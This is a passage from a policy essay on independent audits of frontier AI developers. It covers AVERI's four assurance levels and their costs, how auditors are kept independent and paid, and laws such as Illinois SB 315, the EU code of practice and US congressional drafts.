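An engineer who fears dismissal may give an auditor shorter answers or send every question to a lawyer. But a company can't let its staff hand over customers' data just because an auditor asks for it. Both sides would benefit from a written agreement, made before the audit starts, that lists what named employees can share without further permission. The agreement could also require a record of each exchange, require employees to refer doubtful requests to someone outside their chain of command, and bar the company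 from punishing them for sharing anything on the list. If a dispute followed, that outside person could compare the record with the list.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues set out a broader plan for AVERI, the non-profit that later tested Gemini in Google's pilot. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Every report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so readers could tell how thorough the audit was.

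| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model through an API, some documents and interviews | $300,000–600,000 | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, wider interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples | Waiting periods between jobs in industry and auditing, income from several sources |
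| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Collusion, compromised hardware | Someone other than the developer must pay |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; short-notice inspections, attestation and tests of sample chips | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

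Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The two higher levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose any they own. Fees could not depend on the findings. An audit firm would also avoid relying too heavily on one client, and other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of the firm's income. With clients of equal size, a firm would need at least ten to meet the lower limit and seven to meet the higher one. Few firms could find that many leading AI developers to audit, so Brundage and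 colleagues suggest raising the limit or having firms also work for other kinds of client.

Brundage and colleagues also want an alternative to letting developers pay their own auditors. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy, or customers in high-stakes fields such as medicine. They think insurers are promising because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. But this works only for losses that the policy covers, so an insurer would have little financial reason to care if a model harmed people who couldn't sue. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among the options, and call for urgent research and progress by the end of 2026.

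The Gujarat trial suggests that the AAL scheme should require outside payment of auditors at lower levels, not only from AAL-3. An AAL-1 auditor takes many of the company's statements on trust and so has more opportunity to go easy on it. Gujarat's auditors didn't need deep access to measure dust, but they misreported it because of who hired and paid them. A levy to fund basic audits would also be much easier to arrange than the continuous, unrestricted access that AAL-3 requires.

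Finding enough auditors is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of leading AI at specialised organisations. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for them. The plan would let recent employees advise on narrow technical questions under an independent lead auditor, and it calls for training university researchers to enlarge the pool. Until the pool grows, random assignment could mean choosing among two or three teams, some without the right expertise.

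The labels could also mislead buyers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. A procurement officer at the hospital might see the word "audited" and never ask about the level. Compulsory audits could also lead some small start-ups to abandon their products, a risk that the plan's creators accept. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, which could gain business from compulsory audits. This is a reason for people outside the industry to help set the standards, though it doesn't refute the creators' arguments.

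The plan includes such a body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States. It would inspect audits, have another team repeat some of them, and withdraw accreditation from auditors whose work fell short. The repeat audits would be similar to Gujarat's repeat checks. But the American model lets companies pay their own auditors, which the Gujarat trial did not.

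Brundage and colleagues list hardware attestation only under AAL-4, but a signed test record could help at the lowest level now. It would give a second auditor something definite to check, though it wouldn't make the first auditor more independent.

### What laws and codes require

Illinois will be the first American state to make such audits compulsory. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315, a state law signed in July 2026, requires large developers of leading models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Gujarat already had yearly audits by outside firms when its auditors were misreporting 29% of readings. Whether Illinois does better will therefore depend less on how often audits happen than on which auditors count as independent, particularly whether a developer can choose and pay a firm that wants its business the next year. The model can also change during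 the long gaps between yearly audits.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it by January 2026. According to Brundage and colleagues, the code requires outside evaluations before and after a model's release, unless the company cannot find qualified evaluators. This exception is understandable because so few are available, but it gives a developer a reason not to search very hard. An official list of qualified evaluators would make it easier to check whether the developer could have found one. Tlaie and Farrell propose that national authorities accredit evaluators, starting with evaluations of the most advanced models and the riskiest uses.

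Other EU laws go further. Tlaie and Farrell point out that the Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and all the data relevant to the audit. A law can therefore give auditors access despite trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues would send the auditor's full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

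Access is harder when the auditor is in another country. American export controls may stop a foreign auditor from seeing some technical information, and China requires companies to store certain data locally and get approval before sending it abroad. An enclave could keep the records in the country and send a foreign auditor only an agreed answer, but the law would still have to allow that answer to leave the country.

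An auditor who faces no risk of being sued has less reason to be careful. But a small non-profit that could be liable for a huge AI company's losses might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection only for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

Lawmakers will also have to decide what a valid attestation proves. A regulator could reasonably accept one as evidence of which software and weights a developer tested, provided that outsiders could check the hardware and the code. The developer should still have to show that it reported every run and that the test was suitable. A law that treated a valid attestation as proof of safety would reward developers for attesting to weak tests.

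Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by late 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to third parties. Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for business, but they might be reluctant to reveal a danger that their own agency had missed.

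Anthropic has circulated its own draft legislation, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. That would make it easier to find enough evaluators, but it could also help a developer find a lenient one, unless another rule limited its choice. The draft would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic has useful knowledge of how audits work, but it would also be subject to the rules it was helping to write.

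The draft would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that left drug allergies out of discharge summaries would endanger patients but would almost certainly not meet that standard. The hospital would have to protect its patients through its contract, with a right to see the auditor's full findings on medical errors and a right to stop using the model without penalty if it failed an audit or changed without a new audit.
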